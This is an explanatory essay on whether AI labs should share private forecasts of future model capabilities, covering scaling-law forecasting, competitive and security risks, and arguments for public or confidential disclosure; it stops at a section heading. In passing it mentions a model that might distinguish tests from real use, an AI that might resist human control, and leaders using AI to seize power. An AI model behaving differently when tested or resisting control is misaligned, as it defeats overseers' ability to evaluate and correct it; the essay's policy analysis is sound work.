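# Private capability forecasts and whether AI labs should share them

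## What AI labs forecast and what can be shared

AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, try to predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. Large training runs are expensive and slow, so labs plan their computing, safety work and product launches around the results they expect. They mostly keep these predictions private, so rivals, governments and the public tend to find out what a model can do when the lab releases it or publishes test results.

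Suppose a lab estimates a 70 percent chance that, within a year, its next model will be able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help, an ability the lab's own safety policy classes as dangerous. Nobody outside the company knows about this forecast. If the lab shared it, hospitals, banks and software firms could spend the year repairing their systems, and a government could prepare its security agencies. But competitors might also hear of it, and some might speed up their own work in response. Should the lab tell anyone, and if so, whom and how much?

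### What counts as a capability forecast

A capability forecast is a lab's dated or probabilistic estimate of what its future models will be able to do. It differs from three other things labs disclose.

A measurement describes a model or a company as it is now. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* for how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Outsiders can use such figures to make forecasts.

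A safety warning is about a danger that someone has already seen signs of. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, as defined in the company's policy on dangerous abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI disclosed this a month later in *Research acceleration* (2026). Astra already existed when OpenAI had this evidence, whereas a forecast would have come before there was a model to test.

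A rival can use a training method directly to build a model, but nobody can build anything from the bare statement that a model will be good at hacking by next autumn. This distinction is less clear once a lab shares the evidence behind its forecast, because that evidence often contains parts of the training method.

Capability forecasts come in a few main kinds. A lab may predict a model's pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text after the first stage of training, or its score on a benchmark, a standard test. It may estimate when a model will reach a risk threshold, as in the hacking case. It may also forecast how much faster it will improve its models because AI does part of the research, which is called AI research acceleration.

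Public statements are often vaguer than this. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028, but gave no probability for either. OpenAI also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but outsiders cannot tell from the target alone how likely the company thinks it is to succeed. A government planning for the event would most want to know that probability.

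### How a lab makes a forecast

The best-understood forecasts start from pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of one half. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

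Loss falls quite smoothly as a lab uses more compute, the total amount of calculation in a training run. A lab can therefore train several small models by the same recipe, measure each one's loss on text that it kept out of the training data, and fit a curve to the results. It then extends the curve to the compute it plans to spend on the large model. The usual curve is a power law:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

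Here C is compute, and the lab estimates a, b and c from the small runs. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible loss, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

The exponent depends on whether the fitted curve includes a floor, c. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published scaling laws and reports that nearly all studies find an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out c. Each tenfold rise in compute then multiplies the whole loss by about 0.89. For a fit that includes c, the survey reports an exponent of about 0.154, so a tenfold rise in compute multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.70.

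These two figures are closer than they look. Suppose an invented model has a loss of 2.4, with an irreducible floor of 1.7. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible part from 0.7 to 0.49, so the total falls to 2.19, or 0.91 times its original value. Over one such step the two curves nearly agree, but a long extrapolation depends heavily on the choice of curve. After four steps, a ten-thousandfold rise in compute, the curve with a floor gives a loss of 1.87, while the curve without one gives 1.51, which is impossible because it is below the floor.

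According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy shortly after training began, without using partial results from the run. It fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to results from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, which is closer to a measure of ability. On a subset of the problems, the average negative logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law in compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. Most of the predictions were close, with the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse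 than predicted. On another task, called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Labs still use loss in this way. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

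Dates and research acceleration are harder to forecast, since they depend on people, budgets and future discoveries as well as on compute. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every human working day, but warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such figures. Trends over time can also change abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have put the next improvement of 0.1 four and a half years away, but at the new rate it takes about eight months.

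### Why predicted loss does not settle which abilities appear

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may matter for very little of it. If one token in ten thousand depends on the skill, and the model's loss on those tokens drops by 3, the average loss falls by 0.0003. A lab could predict the average loss to three decimal places and still miss the change.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that pretraining loss predicts performance on later tasks, but that on some tasks performance starts to improve only once the loss drops below a certain threshold. Small models whose loss is above the threshold all score at about the level of guessing, so forecasters can't extrapolate from their scores. The threshold is also usually known only after some model has crossed it.

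Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose losses all lie between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, about 0.876, but scored 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan interprets the comparison to mean that loss tends to set a minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum. This makes loss less useful for safety planning, where the concern is that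 a model will be more capable than expected.

A lab can therefore predict a model's loss with confidence without knowing what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The lab in the hacking case therefore cannot base its forecast on a loss curve alone. It would also need trends in hacking tests, an estimate of what reinforcement learning will add, and a good deal of judgement.

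### Four levels of sharing

A lab that decides to share its forecast must also decide how much to share. The table lists the options for the hacking case, from least to most revealing.

| What the lab shares | In the hacking case | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | The next model will probably cross the threshold within a year | A well-informed competitor thinks the ability is within reach |
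| The number with its uncertainty | 70 percent within 12 months, 90 percent within 24 | How sure the lab is, and roughly how far ahead it may be |
| The evidence | Results of small runs, planned compute, scores on internal hacking tests | How efficiently the lab trains, and what it is spending |
| The method | How the lab trained the small models and turned their results into a probability | How to make the same forecast, and perhaps part of the training recipe |

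The levels are not strictly separate. A single number can reveal a lot to a rival who knows how to interpret it, but is nearly useless otherwise. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token, so comparing the two companies' figures directly would be misleading. A lab can also remove sensitive details from its evidence. When OpenAI published the curve behind its GPT-4 forecast, it set GPT-4's compute to 1 and showed every other model's compute as a fraction of that. Readers could see how well the prediction had worked without learning how much compute OpenAI had used, which the company withheld, citing competition and safety.

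Labs already treat these levels differently. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models and their risks, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The assessment dealt mainly with the present, but a forecast shared without its evidence would likewise require readers to trust whoever made it.

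### Who could use a forecast, and for what

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could disclose before a training run starts, including the model's expected capability level and whether it is expected to approach a risk threshold. The paper builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies voluntarily made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. They promised to be open about how they assess risk, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit." Belfield expects disclosure to add little paperwork, because a company that keeps its commitments should already have these capability and risk predictions.

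Governments could use the time before a model's release to prepare, and Belfield mentions cybersecurity, policing, schools and retraining for workers as areas to work on. In the hacking case, a security agency could press power grid operators and hospitals to fix known weaknesses before the model comes out. Belfield also thinks early notice would make a panicked clampdown less likely, since officials would no longer learn of a powerful model from a company's blog post.

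The government institutes and independent groups that evaluate models could have staff ready when training ends. They could also check whether the forecast is internally consistent. Under scaling laws, a run's length, compute, amount of data and expected capability should roughly match, so evaluators could ask about any mismatch. But competitors can do the same calculation, so a lab that announces its compute and data also reveals part of its forecast, intentionally or not.

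Rivals could respond to a forecast by bringing a release forward to beat an announced date, or by moving money towards a line of research that the forecast makes look promising. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that news of a lab shifting its compute towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automated research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's past losses gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand," but judged shared safety measures to be worth it. A rival that shared the worry might also hold back, if it expected others to do the same.

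Investors would use a forecast to decide what the lab is worth. The company can sell shares for more if they expect a much stronger model, and for less if they expect a delay. Suppliers of chips and electricity could infer how badly the lab needs them. A lab that knows investors and suppliers will read its forecast has a motive to slant it.

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that labs should try to forecast the capabilities of future models, and that people have a right to understand what is going on so that they can prepare or have a say. For example, people who know that AI can generate photorealistic images can be suitably wary of pictures. METR did not ask for immediate publication, and compared the matter to newly found software flaws, which responsible researchers do not necessarily announce at once. Timing also matters to the lab,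 because it may know more than others for only a matter of months.

A forecast can be worth much more or less to the lab than to everyone else. The private value of information is what its holder gains from knowing it, including anything gained at others' expense. The social value of information is what everyone together gains from the better decisions it leads to. In the hacking case, the private value might be a few months' head start in selling a security product, and the social value might be the break-ins prevented because hospitals had time to repair their systems. That social gain has to be weighed against the competitive loss, which is what the lab loses to rivals, suppliers or investors once others know its forecast.

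People take one of three positions on sharing forecasts, depending on how they weigh the risks and benefits. Some think labs should keep their forecasts private, because disclosure gives away the lab's advantage and may make rivals go faster. Others think labs should publish them, so that everyone affected by a new capability can prepare for it and later compare the forecast with what happened. A third group thinks labs should share their forecasts confidentially with governments, evaluators and defenders, but not with rivals.

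## The case for keeping forecasts private

Few people argue outright for keeping forecasts secret, so the case for it comes mostly from the reasons labs give when they withhold something, interviews with their researchers, and objections to proposals for more openness. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, once believed that openness would set off an intense race, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) explains why he changed his mind and now wants labs to tell the public much more. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) Several arguments support his earlier view, and they apply to different levels of sharing.

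### Showing rivals where to look

Much of the time and money spent on research goes to ideas that fail. Suppose a rival has eight plausible ways to make its models better at hacking, only one of them works, and each takes two months to test. Testing them one at a time in random order would take four and a half attempts on average, or nine months. Learning in advance which one works would save the rival seven months, though it would still have to work out every detail itself.

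Publishing a forecast would also give rivals earlier notice of a new capability. Kokotajlo guesses that labs usually announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. If the lab in the hacking case published its forecast a year before the capability existed, rivals would hear about it 15 to 21 months earlier than through an ordinary announcement.

Kokotajlo suggested that labs publish internal test results, give outside researchers access to their models, and let employees speak about how the company uses them. A commenter under his post expected this to leak "a large number of bits" to other developers and speed them up considerably. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so three bits are enough to pick out the right idea from eight. The commenter thought the leak would point rivals to the right research direction, help them secure very large investments,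 and allow distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation requires access to the model, so a forecast alone would not allow it, but the other two concerns also apply to forecasts.

Many researchers expect labs to favor secrecy. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether labs would release models that can do AI research, half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. The wish to preserve a competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews. The researchers were predicting what labs would do with models, not necessarily recommending it.

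Labs apply similar reasoning to information about their models. Anthropic (2023) supported requirements to report on model evaluations, but said the reports need not be public if publication would compromise intellectual property or confidential information. Three years later, it gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's assessment.

This argument applies mainly to a forecast's evidence and method. A rival who learns only that a model will probably cross the hacking threshold within a year can't tell which of the eight ideas works, but could infer that one of them does, which matters if the rival had doubted it. The simplest reply is that a lab can publish the conclusion and withhold the evidence. Kokotajlo also thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. The objector agreed that their disagreement might depend mainly on the size of the speedup, but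 neither of them estimated it.

### What a shift in compute reveals

Some evidence can alert rivals to a lab's progress even though it contains no technical secrets. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs disclose what share of the computing power they use to run models for their own purposes goes to sensitive work such as AI research. Outsiders could use this share to predict capabilities, because a model can often do more when it has more computing power to run on. But a sudden rise would suggest that the lab had begun to automate its research. They worry that a rival that learned of this progress might speed up its own research.

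They propose that labs publish coarser figures, such as normalised or high-level summaries. If a lab can't summarise a figure safely, or if the figure might intensify a race, they suggest that the lab share it with outside reviewers under a non-disclosure agreement or with regulators in a private report. They think the remaining risk of a faster race is minimal.

A coarse summary protects trade secrets better than it keeps rivals from trying to catch up. Suppose the share rises from 20 to 60 percent. The lab could write "a minority" in one report and "most" in the next. This would hide how much computing power it has, but rivals would still see the increase that worries them. Sharing the report confidentially would avoid this problem, provided nobody leaks it.

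Compute figures can also reassure rivals. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that labs should publish how they divide their compute so that others can check whether they are really slowing down. In the paper's example, capabilities research normally takes 66 percent of a company's compute, but only 20 percent when the company is deliberately limiting its pace. A competitor who saw the share fall that far would have less reason to hurry.

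### Helping rivals raise money and drawing in states

A published forecast can help a rival raise money even if it teaches the rival nothing technical. Suppose the rival asks investors for $10 billion, and they would get back $25 billion if a certain capability arrives soon and nothing otherwise. Investors who put the chance at 30 percent expect to get back $7.5 billion, so they refuse. If a leading lab then publishes a forecast of 70 percent, and this raises the investors' own estimate to just 50 percent, they expect $12.5 billion and have a reason to invest.

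Governments might react similarly. A state that had thought powerful AI was decades off could start a national project after reading that a leading lab expected it soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and concedes that a leading company also accelerates the field. Someone who shares these concerns might prefer not to tell such states how close the technology is. Amodei does not draw that conclusion, and he supports placing independent evaluators inside labs.

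Publishing a forecast without its evidence and method does little to answer this argument, because investors and ministers can act on the conclusion alone. A precise probability makes the conclusion even more persuasive.

The usual reply is that the people who matter already know. Another commenter under Kokotajlo's post thought investors and people in the industry probably basically know what is happening, while others can dismiss it as hype because they have no credible source. Labs also have a reason to tell investors about their prospects. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that labs need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and must manage investors' expectations. Kokotajlo expects foreign governments to find out by spying. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

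This reply is only partly convincing. The objector doubted that American companies would spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union had spied on the Manhattan Project. And if the public believes forecasts only from a credible source, the same may be true of some investors and finance ministries, so a lab that publishes a credible forecast to convince the public may convince them too.

### One lab or every lab

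In another reply to the objection, the same commenter agreed that companies have good reasons not to disclose such information on their own, but thought it more useful for safety to ask what would happen if a rule made all of them disclose it. A lab that is the only one to publish its forecast helps its rivals and may get nothing in return, whereas under a rule each lab would also learn from the others. The leading lab would probably still lose the most, since it has the most to reveal.

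A lab that shares may sometimes get something in return even if no rule requires it, as when Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. But private exchanges between labs carry a legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside labs that working with competitors could attract antitrust regulators' attention.

The second commenter thought the main question was whether American labs would spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind. If so, a rule that narrowed the gap would reduce safety spending, and that harm would have to be weighed against the benefits of disclosure, such as involving people outside the companies.

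The objector also suggested that more sharing might speed up the whole field, or slow it down by making secret research less profitable. Ideally, information would flow from reckless companies to careful ones and not the other way. But the companies that protect their secrets best may also be the ones that spend most on safety, in which case a transparency rule would hurt them most. The objector did not find these points very strong, and was sympathetic to the idea that transparency would probably increase spending on safety.

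A common rule therefore makes disclosure fairer between labs, but the field as a whole might still move faster. That depends on how rivals respond, which is the subject of *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026). But if secrecy leaves rivals knowing nothing about each other's progress, they will find it hard to slow down together. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a game-theory paper, *Racing to Ruin*, which concludes that rivals need some transparency as well as trust to do this.

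### Telling thieves what to steal, and when

A trained model is stored as a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A thief may get only one good attempt, since a bribed employee or an unknown software flaw is of little use once the lab has noticed. If a lab announces that a model with strong hacking abilities will probably finish training next autumn, a foreign intelligence service can save its best method until then. The announcement might also attract a criminal group that had never thought of robbing the lab.

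Security, or the worry that capabilities would spread, came up in six of the interviews by Field and colleagues as a reason to keep models internal. Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing details of a lab's safeguards could expose weaknesses in them. Both concerns are about models and their protection, so applying them to forecasts is an extrapolation. Confidential sharing carries some of the same risk, because each reader of a forecast is another person thieves can target. Kokotajlo predicts that this risk would make the White House hesitate to bring outside experts into a secret AGI project.

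A thief can learn from a published forecast's conclusion that there will be something worth stealing, and from its number roughly when. Evidence about planned compute might even show which data centre to watch. The forecasting method is also valuable in itself, and if a lab publishes it, a thief can get it without stealing it.

But defenders need much less precision than thieves do. A hospital can start repairing its systems if it knows the danger may arrive within a year, whereas a thief would want to know the week. A lab can therefore give a wide range of dates and leave out where and how it will train the model. It can also improve its security before it says anything, as OpenAI did with Astra.

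Kokotajlo also thinks company leaders and officials tend to exaggerate the danger of telling foreign adversaries, who will probably know already. It is plausible that a major intelligence service would already know, but less so that a criminal group would.

### Panic, hype and blame

A good forecast can still turn out wrong. If a perfectly calibrated lab gives events a 70 percent chance, about three in ten of them will not happen. But a newspaper might leave out the probability in the hacking forecast and report that AI will be able to break into banks next year. Customers might panic, and legislators might rush through a bad rule. If the ability then failed to appear, people could accuse the lab of inventing a danger to sell its security products.

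Labs already face such accusations. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic is accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending regulation to a company's own advantage) because of its work on AI risks, which includes informing the public and calling for regulation.

Even experts with good access can find the evidence hard to interpret. METR reports that much of what Anthropic redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The public would have less information and less time to study it.

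Kokotajlo gives a less flattering account of why labs might stay silent. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to fear public backlash and chaos, but also, privately, to fear that someone will shut them down or slow their work. The second fear is a poor argument for secrecy, because secrecy could prevent a government intervention that would benefit society. The objector in the comments on his post was unsure how the public would react, and put the chance that public pressure would be bad for safety spending overall at 2 to 20 percent.

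A duty to publish could also make forecasts worse. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to disclose internal governance may discourage companies from examining themselves too closely, in case they have to publish something unfavourable. Similarly, a lab that had to publish every forecast of a dangerous ability might make fewer forecasts or keep them vague, which would harm its own safety planning.

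The risk of misunderstanding is greatest when a lab publishes only its conclusion, because readers can't tell how sure the lab is. A probability and some of the evidence would help them, but the evidence is also the most useful part to rivals. A lab that publishes therefore has to balance the risk of being misunderstood against the risk of helping rivals.

Keeping forecasts private does not prevent alarm, because employees talk. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, November 2026) relayed a report by the news site Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released. A published forecast with a date and a probability would at least be something people could later check.

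## The case for publishing forecasts

People who want labs to publish their forecasts usually expect several benefits. In the hacking case, hospitals and banks would have a year to prepare. Outside experts could check the forecast and point out mistakes. After the year was over, anyone could compare the forecast with what had happened and ask the lab to explain the difference. These benefits depend on different conditions, though supporters often present them together. A lab that published only its conclusion would provide only some of them.

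Most of the arguments for publishing are about what AI models can do now, and extending them to forecasts takes some care. Transformer's article *We need to know what's happening with AI* is an exception. It includes forecasts, and the risks labs expect over the coming months and years, among the things experts want published.

### Giving people time to prepare

Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that labs should disclose new capabilities sooner after noticing them, so that the public has more time to prepare. A forecast would give people even more time. Google made a public forecast when it said its Gemini model could reach a critical level of cyber capability in the "next few months."

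In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped start the evaluation team that became METR, argued that risk would fall considerably if more people understood what language models can do and how that is likely to change. A lab that underestimates its models will spend too little on protecting them from theft. Even a careful lab can go wrong, for example by assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond mainly to what AI can do, unless a disaster makes them act first. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, a benefit he weighed against the danger of speeding up AI.

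He accepted that the same information would attract investment and help researchers make progress. His "wild guess" was that the benefits would be five to ten times as large as the harm from this acceleration. The people trying hardest to build powerful AI were already short of chips and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would do little to speed them up. They also knew the models well, so publication would mostly inform people outside the field.

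Christiano thought some of the acceleration would reverse itself too. If few people work on improving AI agents, easy improvements pile up, and a later rush of investment can let people make them all at once. He estimated that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he could see a case for anything from zero to 0.9 days. He also thought an extra day was worth about twice as much once AI had become very powerful. On those estimates, the half day gained later is worth about as much as the day lost now.

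This last argument is weaker for forecasts. Christiano applied it to agents because he thought they had received too little investment. He estimated that AI progress, averaged over all kinds, causes no later slowdown, and he thought that progress now on more and better chips would speed up later progress too. A forecast that persuaded investors to pay for new chip factories could therefore bring powerful AI closer with no slowdown afterwards. AI is also far more capable than it was in 2023, so by Christiano's reasoning losing a day now does more harm.

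He believed that most AI safety researchers favoured sharing this kind of information. A staff member at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked 47 senior people in the field about funding better measurements of language models' capabilities. Thirty replied, and 25 of them were positive, although the question was about measurements rather than forecasts.

A forecast helps people prepare only if they hear it early enough, believe it and can do something useful in response. All three conditions could be met in the hacking case. It is less clear what anyone should do about an AI that might resist human control, and one critic of capability testing doubted that any workable plan for responding to that danger existed.

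But hospitals and others can prepare for a predicted capability without seeing the evidence behind the forecast, such as a scaling curve. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that a lab tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, without revealing how it achieved it. A lab could publish a forecast's conclusion in the same way, ideally with a probability and a range of dates.

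### Publishing only the best result

One commenter on Christiano's argument agreed that sharing was valuable but worried that labs would compete for the highest score on a published test of dangerous abilities to show that they had the most capable model. Loss figures might have a similar effect. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Kaplan warned that labs could game perplexity, a measure based on loss, and that using it as a yardstick could push them to focus on later stages of training instead.

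The commenter suggested publishing only the best result any model achieved on each task, without naming the model. The evaluation team replied that it already did something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. Ball and Kokotajlo also suggested that labs could disclose information through a government institute, which could keep the lab's name secret.

The same approach could work for forecasts. Suppose three labs privately put the chance of crossing the hacking threshold within a year at 70, 40 and 25 percent. A government institute could announce only that one lab had put it at 70 percent. Defenders would know the danger was close, and no lab would get publicity for being ahead. The institute could instead publish the chance that at least one lab would cross the threshold, which is higher because any of the three might do so. If the labs' chances were independent, it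 would be 1 − (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.75), or about 87 percent.

Anonymity is also weak in such a small field. Each of the two trailing labs knows it did not make the 70 percent forecast, so it has only two rivals to suspect. Investors and governments could react to the announcement even without knowing which lab it came from.

### Letting outsiders check the work

If only a few people see a forecast, they may all miss the same mistake. Kokotajlo makes this argument about safety decisions in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for finding out whether a secret AGI can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of their concerns to take seriously. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the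 calculations, argued and concluded it was safe. He expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation." He thinks openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

He would start by having company leaders promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a lab's models reached a certain score on agreed benchmarks, the lab would have to publish its best internal results on all the capability measures that matter. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise this openly without asking permission. None of these is a forecast, but outsiders could use the results and access to make their own.

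Data published by AI labs has already helped outsiders test forecasts, though those forecasts came from outside the labs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks their models could complete in real work, measured by the time a person would need. At an 80 percent success rate, the scenario implied tasks more than 100 times as long as either company reported. Some of the gap may come from comparing benchmark tasks with messier everyday research. But outsiders could not have found the gap if the companies had kept their figures private.

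Outsiders need to see the evidence behind a forecast to check it properly. An expert who sees only "70 percent within a year" can disagree, but can't tell whether the lab misread its hacking tests or extrapolated a trend too far. If a lab publishes only its number, outsiders can at most compare it with other labs' numbers. That could still help, because two labs that gave 70 and 20 percent for similar models would each have a reason to recheck their forecasts.

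### Total research transparency

In 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project made a much more radical proposal called Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, labs would publish almost everything that happens in the data centres where they train frontier models, including training methods and experiments. They would withhold the model weights, some of the training data and whatever happens in the data centres that serve customers. Outsiders could then make forecasts from nearly the same information as the labs, which would leave little basis for private ones.

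The planners favor openness mainly because it would help governments make better decisions. Officials who want advice on the newest models now have to rely largely on company employees, who have a stake in the answer. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could also point out errors. The planners also expect openness to weaken the race between labs, because a lab would gain less from finding a better training method if it had to share it.

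Ajeya Cotra, who ran METR's review of the risk of losing control of AI at several companies, supports the idea because of her experience with that review. Her team had to show in advance how each question related to the risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. A forecast may likewise be wrong because of something that nobody outside the lab knew to ask about, such as a new training method.

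The planners roughly estimate that 67 percent of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects under total transparency. They put the figure at 47 percent if inspectors released redacted reports, and at 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside secure data centres. They accept the extra leakage because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. They concede that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. A critic of the plan thought the planners underestimated the advantage of being first, and warned that models anyone can already download could become too dangerous once new techniques were published.

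Much of this argument depends on the deal between the two governments in Plan A, which limits how fast companies may advance and so restrains rivals who learn one another's methods. A single lab that published all its research today would give away its methods without any such limit on its rivals. Cotra herself expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

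### Making labs answer for their predictions

OpenAI gave a democratic reason for publishing its account of research acceleration in September 2026. It argued that people everywhere need to understand where frontier AI is likely to go to have a meaningful voice in its development, and that reports on particular risks and incidents are necessary but not enough. The company thought the law should require it and its competitors to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It promised to keep reporting in the meantime, while protecting security and proprietary information.

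Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Voters can hardly judge such proposals without some idea of what AI capabilities to expect. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that competition could intensify if labs lack shared measurements and transparency, whereas the usual worry is that openness makes rivals speed up.

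Kokotajlo worries that if only a few executives and officials know how capable the latest AI is, they could use it to take control of the government before anyone else could object. He once hoped that well-intentioned people would have such AI first, but now thinks that even they would be tempted to take control. A commenter replied that whoever chooses the AI's goals will hold the power, whether or not the public knows about it. Openness helps only if courts, legislatures or voters can act on what they learn.

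To hold a lab to a forecast, people need to know which lab made it, and the forecast needs a date, a probability and a clear test of whether it came true. Someone other than the lab also has to apply the test. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced on time that it had succeeded, based on its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Whether such a system counts as an intern depends on how much direction the definition allows, which OpenAI judged for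 itself.

Ball's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares unaudited disclosure to a law that makes Walmart publish its accounts when no auditors exist to check them. Investors would have the numbers but no reason to trust them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes the related criticism that OpenAI's blueprint asks for comparable transparency reports without setting out what has to be in place first. Reports are comparable only if the labs measure the same things in the same way.

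A single forecast is also weak evidence of how good a lab is at forecasting, and even ten can mislead. A perfectly calibrated lab that made ten independent forecasts at 70 percent would see five or fewer come true about 15 percent of the time. Judging a lab fairly would take a long series of its forecasts, including those that proved wrong.

A lab could build a track record of forecasts without publishing its evidence or method, but a forecast like "will probably cross the threshold" is too vague to score. Publishing forecasts anonymously would defeat the purpose, because readers would not know which lab to question. A government institute that knew the names could still score the forecasts privately.

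## The case for sharing with a limited audience, and the laws that already require it

The third position is that a lab should share its forecast with governments, evaluators and defenders who would use it to prepare, and keep it from rivals who might use it to speed up. In the hacking case, the lab would give its 70 percent estimate to a government security agency through a confidential channel. The agency could then press hospitals to repair their systems without mentioning the lab or its estimate.

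Labs that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already tell the EU's regulator when they expect to have a model in a higher risk category than any they have now. The AI laws that California and New York have passed require less.

### What to tell the public and what to tell the government

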